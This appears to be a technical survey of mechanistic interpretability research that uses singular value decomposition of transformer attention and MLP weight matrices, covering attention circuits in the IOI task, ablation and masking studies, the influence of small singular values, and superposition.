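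The number of terms varied with the head's function. Head 11 in layer 4, which attends to the previous token, mainly used a single term. Head 0 in layer 3, which detects repeated tokens, used a broad set, as expected if it compares whole token vectors. Head 6 in layer 8 repeatedly used the same six or so terms, but a completely different set when it wasn't attending strongly to any token. These results fit Millidge and Black's explanation quite well. Matching on position can use a single direction unrelated to words, while matching on word identity is spread over so many directions that none of them has a topic.

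A low count is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because positive and negative terms cancel. If the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −3, the score is 2, and the first term alone exceeds it. The counting rule therefore gives a count of one, even though all four terms are similar in size.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, add a measure that doesn't have this problem. For contributions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ to relative attention, it is

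$$S = \frac{\big(\frac1n\sum_k |c_k|\big)^2}{\frac1n\sum_k c_k^2}.$$

$S$ is 1 if all contributions are equally large and $1/n$ if only one is nonzero. If four of 64 contributions are equally large and the rest are zero, $S$ is 4/64, so $S$ times $n$ is roughly the number of contributions that matter.

They followed $S$ through the training of Pythia-160M, using heads and token pairs that earlier work had linked to IOI. $S$ fell during training, so attention came to depend on fewer singular vectors. By the end, 1 to 4 terms were typically enough to reach the full relative attention, though some heads needed more.

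They also rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values, and the decline in $S$ disappeared. This result means that low rank or a few large singular values can't account for the sparsity, and that the SVD's own axes are better than random ones. The work on readable token lists mostly lacks this control. They also trained a toy model and proved theorems to explain why singular vectors might line up with features.

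The largest contributions often came from the smallest singular values. Each term's contribution is its singular value multiplied by the projections on both sides, so a term with $\sigma = 10$ and projections of 0.5 and 0.5 contributes 2.5, while one with $\sigma = 1$ and projections of 4 and 3 contributes 12. Someone who translates only the top few singular vectors of a QK matrix into tokens, as is usual for OV matrices, may therefore miss the ones that determine where the head attends. This could partly explain why Millidge and Black found nothing. The directions with the smallest singular values may also be the least stable, because the gaps between singular values are narrowest at the bottom of a spectrum that falls roughly exponentially.

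### Reading a direction from the heads that write to it

One can also interpret a QK direction without tokens or text, by finding out which earlier heads write along it. Merullo and colleagues began with the composition score of Elhage and colleagues and found it too noisy in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads that were known to work together didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They then split the earlier head's OV matrix into its singular terms and scored each term separately. If $w$ is the term's write direction and the later head reads it through its query, the score reduces to

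$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,(u_k\cdot w)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}},$$

where $\sigma_k$ and $u_k$ belong to the later head's QK matrix. It is high if $w$ lies along query directions with large singular values.

They tested this on two kinds of head from the IOI task. Mover heads copy a name to the output, and inhibition heads keep them from attending to the repeated name. One term of an inhibition head (layer 8, head 6), when paired with a mover head (layer 9, head 9), scored 5 standard deviations above the inhibition head's average. The other inhibition heads also had one or two terms that stood out. A head that detects repeated tokens connected to the inhibition heads through two of its terms. However, they found no such channel from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads. The formula gives little weight to directions with small singular values, so it could miss a channel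 that relies on them.

To check that the channels matter, they removed the highest-scoring term from one inhibition head at a time. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. This difference generally fell by 7 to 14 per cent, a fair amount for removing one of a head's 64 terms, but it changed little for one of the four heads.

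A second experiment tested what the channel encodes by replacing an inhibition head's output with multiples of a single write direction. It used 200 prompts, half with the correct name first and half with it second. Multiples of one sign made the mover head attend less to the first name, and multiples of the other sign made it attend less to the second, whichever name was correct. Random heads and other terms didn't have this effect. So the direction encodes roughly "not the first name" with one sign and "not the second name" with the other, which a list of tokens can't show.

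Swapping the channel's content between prompts that differed only slightly removed an average of 97.5 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name and changed its answer in 35 per cent of cases. The corresponding figures were −8 and 0 per cent for a baseline in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, and 111.5 and 45.1 per cent for a direction optimised on data for this purpose. A direction taken from the weights therefore does nearly as well as one found by training.

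Merullo and colleagues used the same channel to explain why GPT-2 small is bad at lists. Their prompts name between 3 and 20 objects, then repeat all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. Changing a single inhibition term could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. With three terms, different regions of the three-dimensional space corresponded to different positions in the list, but from about nine or ten objects the regions became small and fragmented. Setting the three terms to the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51 per cent, which the unmodified model reaches with four. This intervention requires knowing the position of the right answer, so it isn't a way to improve the model, but the results suggest that the model often fails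 because it sets these terms badly.

The experiments relied on years of earlier work on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Without knowing which heads to look at, an analyst would have had to pick the meaningful connections out of a very large number of scores.

### Circuits for a single prompt

The terms a head uses depend on the input, but a score computed from the weights does not, so Franco and Crovella traced connections on actual prompts. They took the few terms behind a head's attention, measured how much each earlier head had written along those directions, and repeated the procedure from the largest contributors. Many earlier heads seemed to contribute to the mover heads when all terms were included, but selecting terms made head 6 in layer 8 stand out. Removing the signal on a connection usually made the model worse at IOI and doubling it made the model better, though the residual stream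 before and after the change had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

Their 2025 version uses relative attention and searches for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, without which the head wouldn't have attended to the token. They also found what they call control signals, which produce attention sinks. According to their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, these signals are on the attended token in GPT-2 and on the attending token in Gemma-2 2B. Cancedda had traced attention sinks to directions that barely affect the logits, so a QK direction that helps produce a sink would probably have a meaningless token list despite being very important.

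Franco, Rohr and colleagues instead treat every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate signal, and they test candidates against the actual attention weight rather than relative attention. They remove the most influential candidates one by one until the attention falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates make up the circuit. In the IOI task and two other tasks, most of the signals found this way use only one singular direction.

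They also labelled the signals of 100 IOI prompts. For each signal, a program found the token pairs in ordinary text where the signal was strongest, and a language model proposed a description. A judge model then used the description to try to tell such pairs from random ones.

| Model | Connections per IOI prompt, 2025 method | Connections, 2026 method | Median accuracy of labels | Signals with a label better than chance |
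|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 0.70 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 0.60 | 31% |

QK directions can be labelled if the labels come from text, but many of these labels are weak. Another study reported a median accuracy of 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features, where guessing would give 0.5 if half of the pairs were random. To pass in the last column, a label only has to work better than chance, but fewer than a third of the signals pass in the largest and newest of the three models.

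The labels agree with what Merullo and colleagues found by a different method. On prompts where the correct name comes second, four heads in GPT-2 small mark that name with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 6 in layer 8 writes the same signal at the last word of the prompt, and the mover head attends to the name because the two signals match. When the correct name comes first, the same mover head receives other signals, with vaguer labels about repeated or mirrored structure.

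Across prompts, GPT-2's circuits depend mainly on the order of the names, while Pythia's depend more on the wording. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and distance in the language family tree was 0.88, but it is based on only six pairs of languages. The method doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so the circuits have gaps wherever an MLP is involved.

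### Paired directions in image models

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat them as tokens, so they have QK matrices but no vocabulary to project onto. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, proposed treating each $u_k$ and $v_k$ as a pair of interacting features, one in the attending patch and one in the attended patch. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes what this study and a later one found as channels for either position or content. Position therefore has its own directions in image models too.

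*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds most of the interaction energy in a few of the top singular terms of an image model trained with labels. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Pythia result, where small singular values often mattered most, because the two studies measure different things. A term can contribute a lot of energy across a whole image without determining which patch gets the attention, like the first term in the example with three keys.

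### Symmetry

The pairing also shows whether a head matches like with like. If $u_k$ and $v_k$ point the same way, the term raises attention between tokens that share a property. If they are perpendicular, it connects two different properties, and the order matters: a pronoun might attend to nouns without nouns attending to pronouns. Saponati and colleagues (2025), in *The Underlying Structures of Self-Attention*, study this through the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of the QK matrix $Q$:

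$$Q = \tfrac12\,(Q + Q^T) + \tfrac12\,(Q - Q^T).$$

Swapping the query and key vectors leaves the symmetric part's score unchanged and reverses the sign of the antisymmetric part's score. A token's score with an identical token depends only on the symmetric part, since the antisymmetric part contributes zero.

Dividing the trace of $Q^2$ by the sum of the squared entries of $Q$ measures the balance between the symmetric and antisymmetric parts. The trace equals the sum of the squared entries of the symmetric part minus that of the antisymmetric part, and it is also the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $Q$. The ratio ranges from −1 (fully antisymmetric) to 1 (fully symmetric). For a single singular term it equals $(u_k\cdot v_k)^2$, which is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular.

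A large random matrix also scores close to 0, so a low value isn't evidence that training taught the head to treat queries and keys differently. A high value is more informative, but like the singular values, it can't distinguish a head that attends to similar tokens from one that avoids them, because both can have perfectly symmetric matrices. The sign of $\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot v_k)$ separates these two cases, as it separates copying from deleting in an OV matrix.

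## What happens when singular directions are removed?

A direction can have a perfectly readable token list and still make no difference to what the model does. The obvious test is to delete it from the weights and run the model again. Deleting one singular term from a matrix $M$ takes a single subtraction,

$$\hat M = M - \sigma_i u_i v_i^T ,$$

and leaves all the other terms as they were. For an input $x$, the output loses the vector $\sigma_i (v_i \cdot x)\, u_i$. Since $v_i \cdot x$ depends on the text, nobody can tell from the weights alone how much a deletion will matter.

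### Deleting the fire direction

Millidge and Black ran this test on head 3 in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium. They gave the model a prompt that strongly suggests the word "fire", deleted the head's singular directions one at a time, and recorded the log-probability of "fire" after each deletion. The log-probability fell substantially more when they deleted the fire direction than when they deleted others. It rose when they deleted a direction about ice, which makes sense if that direction had been lowering the probability of fire words.

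The token list therefore predicted which word a deletion would affect. This evidence is limited, though, because it covers only one word in one head, and layer 22 is so close to the output that few later components could be affected.

Deleting a single direction also rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Millidge and Black attribute this to redundancy, since many layers seem to do similar work, and they expected that a reliable edit would have to remove directions in several places at once. The model may therefore still use a direction even if deleting it has no effect, and the same is true of a whole head.

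A commenter asked what would happen if one deleted every unreadable direction, or every readable one, which would directly test whether readable directions matter more than the rest. Millidge and Black hadn't tried this and suspected that so many deletions would just scramble the model.

### Learning which directions a task needs

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi search for all the directions that a task needs at the same time. They decompose the QK and OV matrix of every head in GPT-2 small, along with both matrices of every MLP, and give each singular term a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. They learn the masks as follows:

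1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version, which differs slightly and has a different answer. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its internal vectors.
2. Run the model on the original prompt with masked OV and MLP matrices. If $x$ is a matrix's input on this run and $x'$ its stored input from the corrupted run, the matrix outputs
$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,\big(m_k\, v_k \cdot x + (1-m_k)\, v_k \cdot x'\big)\, u_k .$$
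3. Adjust the masks by gradient descent, with the weights frozen, to minimise
$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k .$$

The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$, and is zero if the two are identical. The other term adds a small penalty for every direction kept, so a mask stays high only if its direction helps to reproduce the original predictions.

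A term with a mask of zero therefore still writes what it would have written for the corrupted prompt, which keeps the inputs to later layers realistic. QK matrices are the exception: their masks shrink terms towards zero, because adding scores from the corrupted prompt would mix two attention patterns inside one softmax.

Besides IOI, the tasks were completing a phrase such as "from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year, and choosing the pronoun after "So David is a really great friend, isn't".

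| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, masked model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is the most convincing. On IOI, the masked model's accuracy is nine points lower. On the year task, exact match (presumably the share of prompts on which both models have the same top token) is only 0.33. A mismatch isn't necessarily an error, since dozens of years are later than 1314, but without an accuracy figure we can't tell how well the masked model still does the task.

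The "few directions" are also few only relative to the total. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 singular directions when counted this way, so 8.7 per cent would be about 3,200 and 3.2 per cent 1,200. Even 1,200 is far too many to read by hand, though Ahmad and colleagues report a much lower KL divergence for these directions than for those with the largest singular values or for random ones. The masks were highest in heads that earlier work had linked to IOI, which is a useful check because the training procedure did not use that work.

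### A readable direction that the task doesn't use

The pronoun task has the clearest example of a token list that misleads. Three OV directions in late layers of GPT-2 small have lists of gendered words:

| Layer, head | $\sigma$ | Top tokens | Average $v \cdot x$, "he" prompts | Average $v \cdot x$, "she" prompts | $\sigma$ times the difference | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, head 7 | 22.07 | herself, Her, her | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.4 | 0.00001 |
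| 10, head 9 | 9.15 | her, she, She | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| 9, head 7 | 8.87 | His, his, He | 0.115 | −0.453 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The direction in layer 11 has by far the largest singular value and a clear list, yet its mask is almost zero. It writes nearly the same amount whether the sentence is about David or Mary, so it does little to help the model tell them apart.

Deleting the layer 11 direction would give a different result from masking it, though both tests are legitimate. On every prompt, the direction adds about 17 units along a vector that favours feminine pronouns. Subtracting the term from the weights removes all 17 and probably shifts the model towards "he" on all prompts. Deletion therefore measures everything the direction contributes, including its constant part. The mask tests only the 0.4 units that depend on the prompt, which are the part that helps distinguish one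 prompt from another.

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the selected directions influence the answer by replacing the amount along each gender direction with its average for the opposite gender and adding the resulting change to the final residual stream. This changed "he" to "she" in 83.5 per cent of cases but "she" to "he" in only 4.7 per cent. On the "she" prompts, the lead of "she" over "he" still fell from 2.84 to 1.01 logits.

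Doubling the change raised the two rates to 100 and 67 per cent, and multiplying it by five made both 100 per cent. The amplified results are weaker evidence, because adding enough of a vector that favours "she" just before the unembedding will make the model answer "she" whether or not it normally uses that vector. Adding the change at the end also bypasses the later layers that could have compensated for it.

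### Does one head run several computations?

*Beyond Components* argues that a single head performs several separable computations, each along its own singular direction. The main example is head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the mover heads in the IOI task. Three terms of its QK matrix seem to have distinct roles:

- The 1st term gives the first token of the prompt a score 20 to 25 times as high as any other token's.
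- The 7th term separates people from actions. Names score 3.52 on average, and words such as "went" and "gave" score −4.44.
- The 28th term also responds to names, but more strongly to a first mention than a repeat. "Kevin" scores 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.

These descriptions of the terms are useful, but "separable" is too strong. The head adds all its terms together before a single softmax, so no term has its own output. The 7th and 28th terms both raise the scores of names, and one could equally well describe them as two parts of one operation, attending to names. The 1st term, which looks like the source of an attention sink, is more likely to have a separate role, since similar terms appear in other heads and on other tasks.

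One could test the claim by removing each term separately and checking whether each removal causes a distinct kind of error. For example, without the 28th term, the head might fail to distinguish first mentions from repeats while still ignoring verbs. Merullo and colleagues did something similar by removing single terms from inhibition heads. Ahmad and colleagues list as open questions what causal role each direction plays and whether the method works beyond GPT-2 small.

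### Is a trained mask weight-only evidence?

The axes come from the weights, but selecting among them uses prompts, corrupted prompts, the model's own predictions and gradient descent. The masks also depend on the choice of task, and a direction that the pronoun task doesn't need may be vital for another task. So the results don't show that anyone could have found these directions by inspecting the weights. In the layer 11 example, an analyst who looked only at singular values and token lists would have picked the wrong direction first.

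The masks can show whether a task needs fewer singular vectors than directions of some other kind. The right comparison is to train masks with the same budget on other axes, such as random rotations of each head's singular vectors or the neurons of each MLP. If the task needed just as few rotated directions, the sparsity would come from the training procedure and not from the SVD. Random rotation removed the sparsity that Franco and colleagues found in Pythia's QK matrices, so there is some reason to expect that a task would need fewer singular vectors than rotated ones, at least for attention scores.

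### The spectrum of a random matrix

It is natural to assume that the terms with the largest singular values matter most. To test this, it helps to know what a spectrum looks like when a matrix has learned nothing. Fill a large $m \times n$ matrix, with $m \le n$, with independent random numbers of mean zero and standard deviation $s$. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, its singular values all lie between

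$$\nu_- = s\sqrt n\,\Big(1-\sqrt{m/n}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \nu_+ = s\sqrt n\,\Big(1+\sqrt{m/n}\Big),$$

apart from small deviations, and within this range their density is

$$p(\nu) = \frac{\sqrt{(\nu_+^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_-^2)}}{\pi\, m\, s^2\, \nu}.$$

For example, an MLP input matrix might have 1,024 residual dimensions and 4,096 neurons. If its entries start with a standard deviation of $s = 0.02$, then $s\sqrt n = 1.28$ and the initial singular values lie between 0.64 and 1.92. A value of either 5 or 0.2 after training is therefore a sign of learning. For a square matrix, the lower limit $\nu_-$ is zero, so small values are expected even without training.

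In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow compare this prediction with the weights of BERT, Pythia-410m and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three models, query matrices have many singular values above the range, while those of the attention output matrices stay close to it. The MLP matrices of BERT and Pythia have values both above and below the range. In Llama, the gate and up matrices also have unusually small values, but the down matrix doesn't.

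They then check whether singular vectors outside the range align with the model's activations. For each read direction, they find the best-matching eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. These eigenvectors are the independent directions in which the inputs vary. In one BERT layer, the cosine of the best match exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and was much lower in between. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.12.

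However, a singular direction can closely match any eigenvector, including one along which the inputs hardly vary. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the model relies on that direction, so the removal experiments matter more. In Pythia, the directions with large singular values had begun to align with the activations by 1,000 training steps, while those with the smallest values did so only much later.

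Staats and colleagues decompose the query, key, value and output matrices separately, because the law doesn't describe a product such as the OV matrix. The spectrum of a single factor is partly arbitrary, so the attention results need more caution than those for the ungated MLPs of BERT and Pythia.

### Removing a tenth of the spectrum at a time

For the removal test, Staats and colleagues sort the singular values of each matrix and divide them into ten equal groups. They choose one type of matrix, set one group to zero in every layer of Pythia, and measure the increase in perplexity on a collection of books. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

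| Matrix type | Effect of removing each tenth |
|---|---|
| Query, key, value | Largest for the top tenth, then declining steadily |
| Attention output | Small for most of the spectrum |
| MLP input and output | Largest for the top tenth, but larger for the bottom tenth than for those in the middle |

The largest singular values matter most in every type of matrix. In the MLPs, however, the smallest tenth matters more than several groups of larger values. For the MLP input matrix, which reads from the residual stream, a likely explanation is that some input directions are very strong. Training may have shrunk the singular values for these directions to bring the inputs down to a useful size, in which case setting those values to zero would remove a large part of the output.

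Removing singular directions can harm a network even when the spectrum looks random. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. They then removed singular values making up 80 per cent of the total in those layers. The fully trained network's accuracy fell from 53.5 per cent to about 50, while the accuracy of the network with frozen layers fell from 46 per cent to chance. Its later layers had learned to depend on details of the random matrices that the removal destroyed.

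The smallest singular values also seemed to matter more after fine-tuning. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions, accuracy hardly changed, but it dropped sharply when they removed those values afterwards. The NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, *Small Singular Values Matter*, reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential group after fine-tuning.

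Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores its changes mainly in the small singular directions. But fine-tuning can also repair the damage from directions removed beforehand, which may explain part of the gap between removing them before and after fine-tuning. Briefly retraining the model after the later removal would show how much. Their warning that pruning could erase a model's alignment has even less support, since they didn't test it on a chat model.

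### When cutting small singular values helps

*The Truth Is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) presents LASER, a method that keeps only the leading singular terms of a weight matrix in selected layers. In some layers, this raised the model's accuracy on question-answering tasks without further training.

Staats and colleagues attribute the disagreement to fine-tuning. LASER removed singular directions from models that hadn't been fine-tuned for the task, while an earlier compression study that found small singular values essential had fine-tuned its models first. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest tenth of Pythia's singular values mattered without any fine-tuning.

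The two studies also differ in that Staats and colleagues removed a group of singular directions from every layer at once, whereas LASER looks for the places where removal helps. The directions with the smallest singular values can be harmful in a few layers even if removing them from every layer does damage on average.

The two studies also used different measures. Accuracy depends only on which answer is most probable, while perplexity depends on the probability of the correct token. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.35, and removing the small singular terms lowers these to 0.25 and 0.20. If no other answer overtakes them, the model now gets the question right, but its loss has risen from 1.20 to 1.39. In this example, the small terms had raised the probability of both answers, but more so for the wrong one. Removing the same terms from the same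 matrix can therefore improve accuracy and worsen perplexity. A gain from LASER shows that the removed terms were unhelpful for one kind of question, but it doesn't show that they contain only noise.

A more recent experiment confirms that the tail matters in an ordinary pretrained model. *SLORR* (2026) applies plain SVD truncation to all the blocks of a Llama model with 135 million parameters. Perplexity rises from 20.0 to 30.3 when the blocks keep 90 per cent of their parameters, and to 43.6 at 80 per cent. For a square matrix, keeping 90 per cent of the parameters means dropping 55 per cent of the singular values, because storing the matrix as two thin factors reduces the parameter count only after half of the singular values are gone.

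The damage depends heavily on training. When the same model was trained with a penalty that encouraged low-rank matrices, its perplexity was slightly worse before any cut, at 20.8, but rose only to 21.7 at 90 per cent and 22.7 at 80 per cent. There is therefore no general answer to how much the small singular values matter, because a model can be trained so that removing them does little harm.

### Small singular values at the output

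The unembedding is useful for studying small singular values because no later layer can compensate for a change there. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. For each of 1,024 documents, Xu took the final hidden state and replaced its component along the 5 per cent of singular directions with the smallest singular values with the average over other documents. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random directions.

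The changes along the smallest directions necessarily moved the logits less than the random changes did, but in every model they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

This is possible because most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to any one prediction. After "She poured the milk into the", suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half. Raising one logit by $\epsilon$ and lowering the other by $\epsilon$ changes the prediction. The same change to two absurd continuations moves the logits just as far but has almost no effect. In general, let $D$ be the sum of the squared logit changes after subtracting their average, and let $F$ be half their variance with each token weighted by its probability. For small changes, $F$ approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. If the change lies along one singular direction, with the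 unit vector $a_i$ as its pattern over the vocabulary, then

$$\frac{F}{D} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(a_i),$$

with the same weighting. The singular value cancels out. It measures how much all tokens differ along the direction, but the prediction depends on how much the few plausible ones differ, and Xu found that the smallest directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates.

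Removing the smallest singular directions had a larger effect on the prediction, per unit of logit change, than removing random directions in 83 to 93 per cent of documents. The total effect was larger in only 47 to 68 per cent, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. The ratio $F/D$ stayed within about a factor of two of the random value over most of the spectrum and rose steeply only in the last few groups.

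Someone who dismisses a noisy token list may therefore overlook a head that writes along these directions and determines whether the model predicts "cup" or "glass". Truncating by singular value, the usual rule for compression, also overlooks directions that matter for the prediction. When Xu truncated the unembedding this way, the logits changed less than after random truncation, but the loss rose more. Ranking the directions by their effect on the prediction instead gave a lower loss than random truncation.

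## Can singular vectors isolate features in superposition?

Removing a singular direction can show that the model uses it, but the direction may still mix several features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in the residual stream. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, but the SVD returns only perpendicular ones.

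### How features share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress $n$ features into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

Each $x_i$ is the strength of one feature, either zero or a random number between 0 and 1. The column $w_i$ of $W$ is that feature's direction. Without the ReLU, the network does best by storing only the $m$ most important features. With the ReLU, the result depends on how rare the features are. When five features were always present, a two-dimensional network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in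 a pentagon.

Overlapping directions cause interference. If only feature $j$ is present, the readout for feature $i$ is $(w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j$ when it should be zero. The ReLU removes this error if it is negative, and a negative offset $b$ can remove small positive errors. Recovery fails when too many overlapping features are present at once, which rarely happens if each feature is uncommon.

The smallest case of superposition has two features in one dimension, one at $+1$ and the other at $-1$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well each can be recovered. If each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, a ReLU readout recovers about 95 per cent of each one's variance. The best linear readout recovers only half, however rare the features are. If both features are present, they cancel and neither readout can detect them.

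A neuron can respond to several features without superposition if the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neuron axes. The SVD can handle this case because it can return perpendicular directions at any angle to the axes.

### Too few directions, at the wrong angles

An SVD returns no more directions than the rank of the matrix. If a layer represents more features than that, some can't have their own singular vector. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this limit a key reason researchers no longer consider dimensionality reduction state of the art for finding features.

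Even a matrix that reads only a few features can defeat the SVD. Suppose it reads the features $w_i$ with strengths $a_i$ and writes each one to a separate output. Its read directions are then the eigenvectors of

$$M^T M = \sum_i a_i^2\, w_i w_i^T,$$

so each read direction can depend on all the features at once. Take two features that are 84 degrees apart, which is nearly perpendicular. If they are equally strong, the top read direction lies halfway between them, 42 degrees from each. If one is twice as strong as the other, the top read direction is within 2 degrees of the stronger feature and the second is about 8 degrees from the weaker one. A slight overlap therefore does little harm if the strengths differ, but it can ruin the result if they are equal.

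A feature may also occupy only one end of a line, as in the example with two features in one dimension. One singular vector can then represent two features, so reading each end separately can double the number of features an SVD finds. In the toy models, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. This fits Millidge and Black's explanation for the direction with fire words at one end and ice words at the other.

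But an OV matrix turns opposite inputs into opposite outputs, so giving the two features unrelated outputs would require a nonlinearity, such as the one in an MLP.

### Three features in a plane

Three features in two dimensions show both problems. Place their unit read directions 120 degrees apart and write each to a separate output:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^T M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0\\ 0 & 1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

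The rows of $M$ are the features $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. If only the first feature is present, with strength one, the output is $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and a ReLU turns this into $(1, 0, 0)$. The matrix therefore separates the features perfectly as long as they occur one at a time.

Its SVD contains no trace of them. Both singular values are $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid read directions. Changing the strengths breaks the tie:

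| Strengths of $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ | Singular values | Top read direction | Second read direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.22, 1.22 | arbitrary | arbitrary |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2.12, 1.22 | exactly $w_1$ | proportional to $w_2 - w_3$ |
| 2, 1, 1.5 | 2.22, 1.52 | 12° from $w_1$ | 18° from $w_2$ |

Doubling the first feature's strength makes that feature the top read direction, but the second read direction is a difference between the other two features. If $w_2$ were about cricket and $w_3$ about tax law, that direction's token list would have cricket at one end and tax law at the other. A reader might conclude that the layer contrasts the two subjects, when it detects each separately. The exact match for $w_1$ also depends on the symmetry of the other two features, as the last row of the table shows.

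The tie in the first row is part of a general pattern. For $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps between all ordered pairs add up to at least $n(n-m)/m$. Shi and colleagues show that an arrangement reaches this minimum exactly when $WW^T$ is a multiple of the identity, so all singular values of $W$ are equal. The SVD therefore reveals least about arrangements that minimize total interference between features.

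Real features differ in importance, so we wouldn't expect all the singular values to be equal. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that when toy models use their full capacity, the features split into groups. Each group occupies its own subspace, within which all the singular values are equal. An SVD could then separate groups with different singular values, but not the features within a group.

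### A reply from attention heads

These arguments depend on the matrix reading overlapping features. Franco and colleagues argue in their ICML 2026 paper that an attention head may be different, because training can make the features it uses perpendicular to each other.

With an attention head added, the toy model must reproduce a target attention pattern while keeping the features recoverable from the compressed vector. A table $T$ specifies the pattern, where $T_{ij}$ is the amount added to the target score when feature $i$ is in the query token and feature $j$ is in the key token. The total loss combines the error in recovering the features with the error in the attention weights, so training adjusts the feature directions and the head together.

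Their smallest example has 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, training arranges the features in 10 opposite pairs, one per dimension. They then train a head to attend when one particular feature is in the query and another is in the key. Its QK matrix ends up with a single large singular value, whose two singular vectors match the two features. Both features become perpendicular to all the others, so the remaining 18 must share eight dimensions.

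A larger example has 100 features in 50 dimensions. The head has to match 20 pairs of these features, with target scores that fall from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs align with singular vectors, and the singular values follow the target scores.

The alignment develops one pair at a time. In a run with four pairs, the first query-side singular vector reached its final position at around step 1,500, while its matching feature hardly moved. The second kept moving until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly changed direction too. According to Franco and colleagues, training turns singular vectors towards the features because this reduces the attention error, and turns features away from each other because this reduces interference. The SVD can therefore isolate the features partly because training moves them into positions that it can represent.

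One of their theorems supports the second half of this account. It fixes the QK matrix, assumes that the first pair is already aligned, and adds a penalty for overlap between the first and second key features. If some perpendicular arrangement reproduces the attention pattern as well as any arrangement can, the best solution must be perpendicular. This mostly follows from the penalty, but it shows that the head's task needn't prevent a perpendicular solution.

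### The theorem on alignment

Another theorem gives the form of the singular vectors for a head that has to detect a single pair. Let the columns of $X$ be the features that can occur in the query, let the columns of $Y$ be those that can occur in the key, and let $\Sigma_X = XX^T$ and $\Sigma_Y = YY^T$. If the head should attend when $x_1$ is in the query and $y_1$ is in the key, the trained QK matrix is

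$$\Omega^* = \alpha\,\big(\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1\big)\big(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1\big)^T$$

for some positive constant $\alpha$. It has rank one, and its singular vectors are the two features corrected by the inverse of the feature covariance. The correction turns each singular vector away from directions that many other features share, since those are poor evidence that this particular feature is present.

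If the features are spread evenly, $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors match the features exactly. The three features at 120 degrees meet this condition. Their even spread makes the SVD exact for a head that reads only one of them, but useless for a matrix that reads all three. Whether the SVD can isolate features therefore depends on how many the matrix reads as well as how many the model has.

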